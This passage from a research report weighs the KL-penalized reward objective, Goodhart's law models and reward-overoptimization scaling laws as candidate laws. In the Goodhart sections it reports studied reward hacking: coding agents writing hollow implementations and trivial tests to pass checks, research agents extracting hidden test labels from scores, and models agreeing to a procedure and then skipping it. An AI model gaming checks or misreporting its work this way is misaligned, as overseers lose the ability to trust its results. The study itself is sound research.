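Others change the divergence. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) swaps the order of the two distributions, or uses a symmetric measure, to keep a model's answers varied. With D(π₀ ‖ π) as the penalty, the solution is no longer exponential. It becomes

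π(y) = β π₀(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the two-response case λ is 1.31 and the good answer gets 0.81, not 0.88.

When AI agents work on long tasks, some machines generate attempts with an older copy of the model while others train the newest one. In *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhang (2026) uses the older copy as the anchor, penalizing divergence from it. He shows that four existing training methods follow from this version, depending on whether the policy chooses a whole response or the next token, and whether the score is a reward, a win rate, a preference score or an advantage (how much better a choice does than the policy's average). The first choice matters because the best token-by-token policy is generally not the best policy over whole responses. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses the same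 solution further from language models, in a proof where the options are entire policies.

### Recipes that leave out the KL term

Many recent recipes set β to zero. Most of them train models to reason, using a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. *DAPO* (2025) has no KL term, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes removing it as common practice. The Olmo developers wanted the policy to move more freely and saw no overoptimization or instability as a result. They had trained their previous model, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), with a β of 0.1. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers of Skywork-OR1 found that the penalty pulled their model back toward its starting point, and its score on a mathematics competition stopped improving. The developers of *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because the policy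 and the reference model did not both fit in their GPUs' memory.

Other teams still use the term sometimes. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *Frontier Learning* (2026) uses none by default but adds a very small one in long runs to keep the model's outputs from becoming too uniform. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the penalty made errors increase during training when rewards were rare and came only at the end.

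This pattern fits the reasons for the penalty. A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from π₀, but a program that checks arithmetic does not. With such a program, leaving out the penalty is like leaving air resistance out of the falling stone's equation, and it counts against the special version of the formula with a fixed reference policy and a fixed penalty weight.

But the schema predicts much less about these recipes. When β is zero, every policy that always answers correctly is equally good, and the formula does not determine which one training will produce. DAPO clips each update to limit how far it can push the policy, but calling this a hidden penalty would stretch the theory unless someone wrote the penalty down. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, did so for the method behind the Kimi models, which applies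 a KL-penalized step without naming it. They found that clipping serves instead to limit the noise from reused samples. Whether the penalty is present during training also seems to matter. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) compared runs that had moved equally far from the starting policy, and those trained without the penalty had different preferences within a class of responses from those trained with it.

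### An objective that engineers choose

The most serious objection to treating this formula as a law is that it is a design choice and makes no claim about the world. Planets moved as they do before anyone wrote down f = ma, but nothing maximizes reward minus β times divergence until an engineer programs a computer to try. If she dislikes the result, she changes β, the reward or the whole objective, but the result hasn't refuted anything. Observation cannot refute the solution either, because it is a theorem.

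Any path satisfies Newton's f = ma if one may choose the force afterwards. Similarly, Rafailov and colleagues prove that any policy π that gives every response some probability is the best policy for the reward β log(π/π₀), where π₀ is the reference policy and β is the weight on divergence. So the reward-minus-divergence formula on its own rules out almost nothing, and it becomes testable when somebody fixes π₀, β and the reward in advance.

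Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, came close to doing this. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to choose the next of 8 safety tests, or the next of 12 checkpoints in a physics problem. From the model's choices before training and the known rewards, they predicted how the probability of each choice would change over eight rounds. The predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.76 for the safety tests and 0.89 for the physics problem. However, they first had to fit a value of β to each task, and the fitted values were three times the nominal value or slightly more. The models had moved in roughly the predicted direction, but less far than the nominal β implied, which Song and Zhu attribute to the limited number of updates. Fitting one number per task is a small concession, because that number applies to every possible transition, and the safety-test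 task alone has 56.

The comparison with mechanics answers only part of the objection. The formula describes only systems that somebody has trained toward it. Physicists can also calculate the force on a planet from the law of gravitation, while alignment researchers have no such law for what people want and must take r from a reward model or a checking program. A developer can use the formula to predict where training on r should lead, but not to judge whether r is worth pursuing. The penalty cannot make up for a bad proxy, and it can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are too common.

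### Applying the six steps

The objective passes step 1 as written. At step 2, developers set β themselves and can read off the probabilities that π and π₀ assign to a response. But they have to estimate the divergence from samples, which goes wrong more often than one might expect. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that one way of putting the estimate into the training code amounts to having no penalty, and that the form used in GRPO, a popular training method, pushes the policy in a somewhat wrong direction. So a paper that reports a β may not have tested the objective.

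The formula clearly passes step 3. DPO requires a premise about how people choose, and Zhang's version requires knowing which copy of the model produced the data. Neither premise helps with the other problem. DPO also satisfies step 4, since nothing in the original objective suggests that one could train on preferences without a reward model.

The record at step 5 is shorter. Huang and colleagues studied why training can stall far from π*. They prove that a standard method can need exponentially many steps even if π₀ gives the best answer at least one time in six. Expected reward rises throughout, but the best answer becomes so rare that the model hardly ever learns from it. A fixed penalty does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit a near-perfect policy is also too weak to keep the best answer from becoming rare. Their remedy is to penalize strongly but keep resetting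 the anchor to the latest policy. In the two-response case, two rounds at β = 0.5 each multiply the odds of the good answer by e², which brings its probability to 98 percent. They kept the general form and changed a special version, as astronomers kept f = ma when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. The change also led to a new guarantee that the number of training steps depends on how often π₀ already finds the best answer.

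Step 6 is the easiest because many people have written their own versions and calculated with them, including many who would not call themselves alignment researchers. The solution is older than RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues trace it to earlier work, including a 2007 paper on controlling robots. Song and Zhu treat β as a temperature and negative reward as energy, as in statistical physics.

As of December 2026, reward minus divergence is a working schema, with a reservation at step 5 because few people have tested its quantitative predictions on trained models. It describes how optimization changes a policy but does not address how the reward relates to what people want.

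## Goodhart's law: from four named variants to proxy equals goal plus error

The reward-minus-divergence formula takes the reward as given. Goodhart's law concerns what happens when the reward is only a proxy for what people want. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in a 1975 paper on UK monetary policy, writing that a statistical pattern will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Suppose a central bank notices that spending rises and falls with bank deposits, and limits deposits to limit spending. Banks and their customers then find other ways to lend and borrow, so deposits stop predicting spending.

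Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with rewording the remark in 1996 and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it in 1997. Her version is the best known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart was describing an economy full of people who respond to policy, but Strathern's version applies to any measure that anyone pursues for any reason.

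People can therefore cite Goodhart's law in arguments that don't need it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies it to AI benchmarks. Once developers train on data that includes the test questions, or tune a model to please its raters, the score increasingly measures the tuning. But the paper's underlying argument is that a high score on a fixed sample of questions can't show how a model will do when the questions change, which would be true even if nobody had ever tried to beat the benchmark.

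### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four variants and gives each a small model. In the paper's setup, a regulator wants a high value of a goal G but can see only a proxy M, and keeps the options for which M is above some threshold.

In *regressional* Goodhart, M equals G plus random noise. Options with a high M tend to have a high G, but their noise also tends to be positive, so their G is predictably lower than their M. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. If a reward model makes random errors and a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 100 answers, that answer is probably good but overrated. Manheim and Garrabrant think this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

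In *extremal* Goodhart, the highest values of M lie where the old relation between M and G no longer holds. The regulator may have fitted too simple a formula, so that M = G + G′, where G′ is small over the range anyone has observed and large outside it. Or the relation itself may change at some point a:

G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a

One example of this is a wind gauge that reads too low beyond its design speed. Another is a reward model that gives its top score to a rambling 5,000-word answer after training on answers of up to 300 words, among which longer ones were usually better.

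*Causal* Goodhart happens when the regulator changes something instead of choosing among existing options. If a teacher alters the grades, M rises without the students learning more. The regulator can also act on a step between G and M, or on a common cause of both. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives an example from programming. Unit tests usually accompany good code because careful programmers produce both, but a language model can add passing tests without taking the same care.

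*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other agents with their own goals. The regulator selects on M = G + X, and an agent who knows this selects on its own goal multiplied by X. If X averages zero, the agent's measure is uncorrelated with its goal over all the options. But the regulator keeps options with a high X, and among those the agent's measure and goal are positively correlated, so the regulator ends up serving the agent's goal. An agent can also respond to an incentive by finding a cause of M that the regulator never considered, as in the story of people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes AI research agents that learned the right label for a hidden test example by submitting both possible labels and comparing the scores, without improving their method.

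Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart and others originally discussed, because nobody had laid out the original terms formally. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the law was about, and that the adversarial one is too broad to be very useful. The first objection seems historically correct, because Goodhart's example involved people reacting to a policy, which random noise in a reward model doesn't do.

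### What researchers do with the labels

A taxonomy can be useful without derivations, but people should be able to sort cases with it and agree on the result. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* tries to sort the behaviour of coding agents. It labels as extremal 2,243 runs with hollow implementations, which satisfied the automatic checks without doing the work. Its example of extremal Goodhart, trivial tests that cover every line of code without testing the logic, is nearly the same behaviour as its example of causal Goodhart, tests that pass without the usual effort behind them. Its definition of regressional Goodhart, a correlation that weakens under optimization pressure, is close to Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of all four variants together.

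Other papers mention the taxonomy without applying it. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) cites it alongside Goodhart's paper in support of Strathern's sentence. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also starts from Strathern's sentence, but sorts cases into its own four levels, according to whether a model exploits surface features (such as length), shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator or the environment.

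*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) makes the most ambitious use of a variant's name. The paper studies models that promise to follow a procedure, such as opening each file separately, and then don't. Its theorem assumes that the training reward depends only on the model's text, that the user cares about the model's behaviour, and that the same text can accompany different behaviours. Some of the highest-reward policies therefore serve the user better than others, although they all earn the same reward. In a remark after the proof, Shin calls the theorem a "specialization" of Goodhart's law, of the regressional kind.

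Shin's argument isn't a specialization of M = G + noise in Díez and Moulines's sense. That would require specifying the noise and then selecting on M. Shin's proof never writes the reward as utility plus noise, and every step still holds without the remark about Goodhart's law. The proof also needs a premise that Goodhart's law doesn't supply. If two behaviours earn the same reward, the reward gives no reason for training to prefer the worse one, so Shin adds the premise that training favours the shortcut. The experiments give this some support, since Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten default sessions and followed it in none. But a single correction prompt fixed the problem in 30 out of 30 sessions, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the gap as structurally inevitable.

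### Goal plus error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, keep the regressional equation but leave the kind of error open:

M = G + ξ

Here the discrepancy ξ is defined as M − G, so the equation is true of any proxy and any goal. (Majka and El-Mhamdi reverse the sign of ξ in one place, but their results use this form.) Deriving a result requires assumptions about how G and ξ are distributed and how optimization works. El-Mhamdi and Hoang model optimization as conditioning, which means keeping only the options for which M exceeds a threshold m, then raising m. If the options are a language model's responses and a fraction α of them survives, the KL divergence from the original policy is ln(1/α). For example, keeping the top 1 percent gives a divergence of 4.6 nats.

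Suppose G and ξ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, Var(G) is 4 and Var(ξ) is 1. The best estimate of G, given M, is then

M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)) = 0.8M

As m rises, the surviving options cluster just above it, so their expected G grows like 0.8m. The correlation between G and M among these options shrinks, to about 4.5/m for large m.

| Options kept | Expected M | Expected G | Correlation of G and M |
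|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| M > 5 (top 1.3 percent) | 5.8 | 4.6 | 0.54 |
| M > 10 (about 4 in a million) | 10.5 | 8.4 | 0.37 |

The correlation fades because the survivors all have nearly the same M, while their G still varies with the error. M is now a poor predictor of which survivor is best, but selecting on it has worked very well. Strathern's sentence is therefore true here if a good measure means one that correlates with the goal, but false if it means one worth pursuing. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case *benign* Goodhart.

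A developer can also correct for it. *Embedded Agency* considers regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat, using Bayes' rule. In this example, that means multiplying every score by 0.8. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses a similar split, in which a share ρ² of any gain is genuine and the rest is gaming. The correlation ρ is 0.89 in the example, so ρ² is about 0.8.

Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the Gaussian case to errors that depend on the goal. If c is the covariance of G and ξ, the expected goal grows like

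m × (Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2c)

With the same variances, a covariance of 1 lowers the multiplier from 0.8 to 0.71, and a covariance of −1 raises it to 1. The numerator is the covariance of G with M, so the expected goal rises with m whenever G and M were positively correlated before selection. If G and M are jointly normal, then, a proxy that helps at first never becomes harmful, however hard anyone optimizes it. If the goal rises and then falls under stronger selection on the proxy, G and M were not jointly normal.

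### Heavy-tailed errors

An error is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that such errors can change the outcome completely. Suppose G is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and two independent errors have the same variance, so that the starting correlation is 0.89 in both cases, as in the Gaussian example. One error is exponential, and the other follows a power law, exceeding x with probability (0.1/x)^2.5 for any x above 0.1.

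| Threshold m | Expected G, exponential error | Expected G, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

With the exponential error, raising the threshold m above 1 removes the same proportion of options at every level of G, so the mix of survivors stays the same and the expected goal stops improving. With the power-law error, an option with G = 1 passes a threshold of m = 2 if its error is above 1, while an option with G = 0 needs an error above 2, which is 5.7 times less likely. At m = 5 they need errors above 4 and 5, and the better option is only 1.75 times as likely to pass. As m rises further, this advantage disappears and the expected goal returns to 0.5, its value without selection.

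El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the exponential case *weak* Goodhart, because further optimization is useless, and the power-law case *strong* Goodhart, because it does harm. They judge strength mainly by whether the correlation among the survivors is zero or negative. It becomes negative under a power law because options with a low G need a larger error to pass the cutoff, and a larger power-law error tends to overshoot it by more. They suggest keeping at least about the top half of the options when the starting correlation is 0.9. This is more cautious than the example above requires, since the expected goal there keeps rising until only the top tenth remain.

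Heavy tails do no harm if extreme values of the goal G are more common than extreme errors. When both follow power laws and this condition holds, the correlation between M and G among the survivors approaches 1 as selection on M gets stronger, so M becomes a better measure. This is a counterexample to Strathern's sentence if the sentence is read as a universal law.

The same paper simulates a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how much its suggestions change a user's tastes. Measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. Among 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the algorithm, the one with the highest measured score (61,099) had a true score of 986. The highest true score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider this compelling evidence about real systems, but the simulation suggests how a heavy-tailed error could arise from an ordinary mistake about one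 number.

Heavy tails also undermine the KL penalty. Majka and El-Mhamdi summarize a result from Kwa and colleagues' *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, there is always a policy with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a small penalty and a low true reward. For example, suppose the starting policy gives a response that the reward model overrates by a million with probability 10⁻¹², and training raises that probability to one in a thousand while leaving the rest of the policy almost unchanged. The average proxy reward goes up by about 1,000, while the KL divergence is only about 0.001 × ln(10⁹), or 0.02 nats. Users see practically no improvement, because 999 responses in 1,000 are the same as before.

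This trick fails when the error is normally distributed, because the probability of an error of size R falls like exp(−R²/2). The penalty in nats for moving some probability there therefore grows with R², faster than the reward. If the error follows a power law, the penalty grows only with ln R. A real language model has a finite number of possible responses, so the power law can't hold for arbitrarily large errors, but it only needs to hold up to errors large enough for the reward to outweigh the penalty.

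### When the error depends on the goal

The tail results so far assume that ξ is independent of G, which is often implausible. For example, a reviewer may judge honest business plans about right but badly overrate a few fraudulent ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that with such dependence, selecting on M can push the expected goal down without limit. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of G, but its tail gets heavier as G gets worse.

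Majka and El-Mhamdi also found that when the error depends on the goal, a lighter-tailed error can do more damage than a heavier-tailed one. The reverse holds when the error is independent and the goal is light-tailed. In their example, the goal G is exponential with mean 1, and large errors occur mostly when G is small. The overall probability that the error exceeds x is (1/x)^(b−1), so a larger b means a lighter tail. Among cases that pass a large threshold m, the expected value of G is close to (1/m)^(b−1). At m = 10, this is 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5.

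However, the reversal depends on how one measures optimization. The expected goal and the probability of passing the threshold have the same formula here, so the expected goal is roughly the fraction of options that pass. If someone keeps the top 1 percent, the expected goal is about 0.01 whatever b is. At a fixed threshold, a lighter tail looks worse only because fewer options pass, and the rarer errors that let them pass go with lower values of G. A developer who measures optimization pressure in nats or by the number of samples would see no effect of tail thickness in this example.

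In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use these theorems to argue that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on optimization. The examples above support the claim about the breaking point, since a starting correlation of 0.89 was compatible with a goal that rises forever, levels off or falls. But they don't show that the goal usually falls. That depends on the tails of real proxies' errors, and Majka and El-Mhamdi leave measuring those tails to future work.

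### Models that start elsewhere

Several other papers formalize Goodhart's law or reward hacking without assuming anything about tails. In Shin's summary, Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward *hackable* if some switch from one policy to another raises the proxy and lowers the true utility, and *unhackable* otherwise.

This standard is very demanding. Suppose three responses have true values of 0, 1 and 2, and a proxy scores them 0, 1.5 and 2, which ranks them correctly. A policy that gives the worst response 30 percent of the time and the best 70 percent averages 1.4 on both the proxy and the true value. A policy that always gives the middle response has a proxy score of 1.5 but a true value of 1, so switching to it from the first policy raises the proxy score and lowers the true value. If every mixture of responses is available and neither the proxy nor the goal is constant,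 the proxy can avoid all such pairs only if it is a rescaled copy of the goal. Optimizing a hackable proxy can still end well, as in this example, where the policy with the highest proxy score also has the highest true value.

Karwowski and colleagues (2023) give a geometric explanation of Goodhart's law in Markov decision processes. The available policies form a region with flat sides. Training moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it reaches a side, and then has to move along that side. Suppose an agent divides its effort between x and y, subject to 2x + y ≤ 2, and the goal is x while the proxy is x + y. Starting from zero, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to increase both equally until each is 0.67. After that, the agent can raise the proxy only by reducing x, since each unit of x it gives up makes room for two of y. It ends with x = 0 and y = 2, so the goal rises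 to 0.67 and falls back to zero without any randomness.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study proxies that omit some features of the goal. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes their result as a formal version of the intuition that leaving out some of our preferences can be catastrophic once an AI uses resources optimally. The features compete for the same resources, so an optimizer keeps taking resources from the omitted features until none are left.

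Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a similar conclusion from economics. Their agent divides a limited amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which are evaluated. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the evaluation, rather than the designer's real objective, drives the agent. Suppose there are two equally important dimensions, 10 units of effort, and quality in each dimension equals the square root of the effort put into it. The best division is 5 and 5, for a total quality of 4.47. If the evaluation covers one dimension at its true weight and λ is 0.5, the agent gives the other dimension half as much weight. It puts 8 units into the covered dimension and 2 into the other, for a total of 4.24. At λ = 0.9, the division is 9.9 and 0.1, and the total falls to 3.46.

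They also calculate how coverage changes as agents get more tools. If every pair of tools interacts and adds a dimension of quality, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. An evaluation team that covers two dimensions per tool would then cover 36 percent of them with 10 tools and 4 percent with 100.

Wang and Huang argue that no alignment researcher should deny their axioms, but their main result needs further assumptions. One is that the agent gives uncovered dimensions less weight relative to covered ones, which makes its neglect of them unsurprising. The proof also assumes that effort on one dimension never improves another. If careful reasoning improves both the tested and the untested parts of a program, an agent that tries only to pass the tests may still do well on the rest.

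*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* examines how many bits of information about the true reward a proxy must contain. Unless that number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes expected proxy reward will cause a catastrophe, doing worse than a policy that ignored the proxy. The paper presents this as a formalization of Goodhart's law and pairs it with a more hopeful "Goldilocks' Law", which holds that a modest number of bits can be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. As with the power-law error, optimization helps up to a point and then hurts, but here that point depends on the agent's capabilities.

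### One schema or several theorems

One can write most of these models as M = G + ξ, because ξ is whatever separates the proxy from the goal. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, ξ is minus the value of the omitted features, and in the example of the flat-sided region it is y. This translation is easy but doesn't help with the proofs, which use budgets, linear geometry or counts of bits, and never the distribution of ξ. Wang and Huang do specialize an existing model, but it is the model of employees with several tasks that the economists Holmström and Milgrom published in 1991, not M = G + ξ.

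The tail results for the Gaussian, exponential and power-law cases all start from M = G + ξ, where the proxy M equals the goal G plus an error ξ. They specify distributions and calculate how selecting for M above a threshold affects G. Kwa and colleagues' result keeps the equation but replaces the threshold with a KL penalty. Extremal Goodhart also fits if the error depends on the region, as does the adversarial model if an agent controls part of the error. Causal Goodhart needs more than this equation, because we can learn what students with high grades are like by conditioning on high grades, but not what happens when a teacher raises everyone's grade. To cover that case, the general form has to leave open both how ξ is distributed and how the optimizer changes the options.

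The equation has a family of special cases. Skalse, Karwowski, Zhuang, Wang, Huang and their co-authors have proved or proposed separate results under the same name.

### Verdicts on the saying, the taxonomy and the equation

Strathern's sentence is a slogan. At step 1 it becomes "for every measure, if people optimize it enough, it stops being a good measure". Step 2 requires a definition of "good", and the Gaussian case shows that whether the claim is true depends on that definition. It fails step 3 because applying it to a benchmark instead of a school exam changes only the nouns. It is still a useful warning to anyone about to reward people or train a model based on a number.

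Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants are a taxonomy whose categories overlap somewhat. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* shows how easily one behaviour can receive two labels. The distinctions still help with choosing a remedy. A developer who faces only regressional Goodhart should keep picking the option with the highest score but discount that score. One who faces extremal Goodhart should stop before the scores leave the range where anyone has checked them.

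The equation M = G + ξ comes closest to a working schema. At step 2 it is true by definition, like f = ma, and it gains content when someone specifies the distributions. It passes step 3 on paper, because a power-law error requires a different calculation from a normal one. But researchers have mostly chosen these distributions for convenience. Nobody has derived the tail of a reward model's errors from its training, as a physicist derives a pendulum's equation from its string. The equation does best at step 4, because few people would have guessed beforehand that two proxies with the same correlation and error variance could lead to opposite results, or that a policy could defeat a KL penalty with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats.

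As of December 2026, the equation stops at step 5. The theorems describe what happens as m goes to infinity, under distributions that hardly anyone has compared with real errors, and usually nobody can observe G. Step 6 is half met. Majka and El-Mhamdi credit the general form both to El-Mhamdi and Hoang and to Kwa and colleagues, so more than one group calculates with it. Many others only write down a gap between score and true quality. Akhbari, for example, argues in words that a search over more attempts is more likely to return one that the evaluator overrates. He could have used the equation to calculate the size of the overrating, which is about a fifth of the winning score with normal errors and the variances used above.

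## Measured laws of reward overoptimization

Researchers can rarely test M = G + ξ on a real reward model, because they can't observe the goal G. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) addressed this by using a large reward model in place of people. They defined a response's true value as the score this "gold" model gave it. They then trained smaller proxy models to imitate the gold model, optimized a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell, along curves simple enough to fit with two constants. Later researchers have reused these curves, extended them and tried to derive them.

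### A gold model in place of people

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 pairs of answers, each pair to the same prompt, and labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained the proxies on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling in some experiments and reinforcement learning in others. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

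The formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The gold score R followed

R = d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

Each method has its own constants a and b. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but β is already the weight of the KL penalty.)

The best-of-n curve has slope a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). One chart caption in the paper mistakenly gives a/(2b), the peak's position, as the maximum score. The reinforcement learning curve has slope a − b − b log d, so it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b exp(a/b − 1).

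With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. That is a divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The score would fall back to zero at 25 nats, but nobody would see this happen, because it would take about 200 billion samples per prompt.

Larger proxies had a smaller b. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the constant a hardly changed, so Gao and colleagues held it fixed and let only b vary. The formula for the peak's location has b in an exponent, so a modest change in b moves the peak a long way. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1.

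The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it correctly predicted new results. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and it still fit when they extended the experiment to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. They settled on it after other forms had fitted or extrapolated worse, and it can't be right near d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

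That flaw affects a result that Gao and colleagues derived from the formula. Suppose developers collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model k times, and the policy covers a distance of d/k each time. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is higher by b d log k than if the policy had covered d in one run. But then developers could make the gold score as high as they liked by retraining often enough. Gao and colleagues accept that the result holds only up to some value of k, and they did not test it.

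"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found no equally neat formula for the effect of the number of comparisons used to train the proxies. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the best gold score at a given KL divergence, and worked much like stopping the training early.

### The same hump without a reward model

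Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, are still prone to overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven penalty weights for each method. Their gold score was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

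Performance again rose and then fell as the divergence grew. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest hardly declined under IPO. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the data don't show which of the two is better.

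The cause also seems to be different. Gao and colleagues mostly blamed proxies that misjudge unfamiliar responses, while Rafailov and colleagues point out that preference data leave a DPO policy badly underdetermined. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and the data contain one vote for each over the other. Any policy that keeps the two equally likely minimizes DPO's loss. That includes (0.5, 0.5, 0), but also (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), which usually gives a third answer that nobody has judged. Because the same curve fits both situations, we can't infer the mechanism from the fit.

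### Deriving the rise

In a forum post about their paper, *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues wrote that they suspected deeper theoretical reasons for the good fit. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias offered a theory of part of the curve in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They studied how much a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons. They call that number M, but this report uses C because M already stands for the proxy.

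Their model has a large pool of responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p. Somebody chooses C pairs without knowing the rewards and learns which response in each pair is better. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards. If an informed policy diverges from it by at most K nats, its expected gain in gold reward is at most

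σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pC)})

The proof bounds the gain twice, once by K and once by C.

The bound in K follows from the reward-minus-divergence objective. No policy can score higher on that objective than β log Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the starting policy. If r is the gold reward measured from its mean, Z is exp(σ²/2β²), so β log Z is σ²/2β. Any policy within the budget therefore satisfies

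gain ≤ βK + σ²/2β

This holds for every positive β, and the right-hand side has its minimum, σ√(2K), at β = σ/√(2K). Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, had already proved this half for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

For the bound in C, note that C comparisons involve at most 2C responses. The data say nothing about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best admissible response among those 2C, or an unknown one if they are all below average. Let B be the gain from doing so. For any positive t, exp(tB) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t × reward) over the admissible responses in the data. On average there are at most 2pC of these, and each contributes exp(t²σ²/2), so

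average of exp(tB) ≤ (1 + 2pC) exp(t²σ²/2)

The exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials. Taking logarithms and dividing by t then gives

average of B ≤ log(1 + 2pC)/t + tσ²/2

This has the same form as the first bound, with log(1 + 2pC) in place of K and 1/t in place of β. Its smallest value is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pC)).

With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pC) is log 6,001, or 8.7 nats. The bound is 2 at a budget of 2 nats, 3 at 4.5 nats and 4.17 at 8.7 nats. Larger budgets don't raise it further. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this maximum only to 4.69.

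Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons lets a policy gain at the same rate, up to a constant. The set contains every pair among about √(2C) responses, which gives a complete ranking of them. The data term in this guarantee is log(p√(2C)), only 2.0 nats in the example. The theory therefore allows the plateau to begin anywhere from very roughly 2 to 9 nats.

These results describe the best possible policy, which ordinary training may not reach. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, found that best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit on a safety task and a summarization task, while the reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO fell well short. So the constants that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning probably depend on the training algorithm as well as the proxy.

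### Testing the square root of a logarithm

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained ten versions of each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each version, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. They repeated this with samples reweighted to approximate π*, the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Then they fitted a constant plus a multiple of √log C to the peaks.

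With noiseless labels, the fit explained 97 to 99 percent of the variance (R²) for every proxy size and both methods. With realistic noise in the labels, it explained about 95 to 96 percent. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, the R² was 0.992 for √log C, 0.803 for √C and 0.571 for C.

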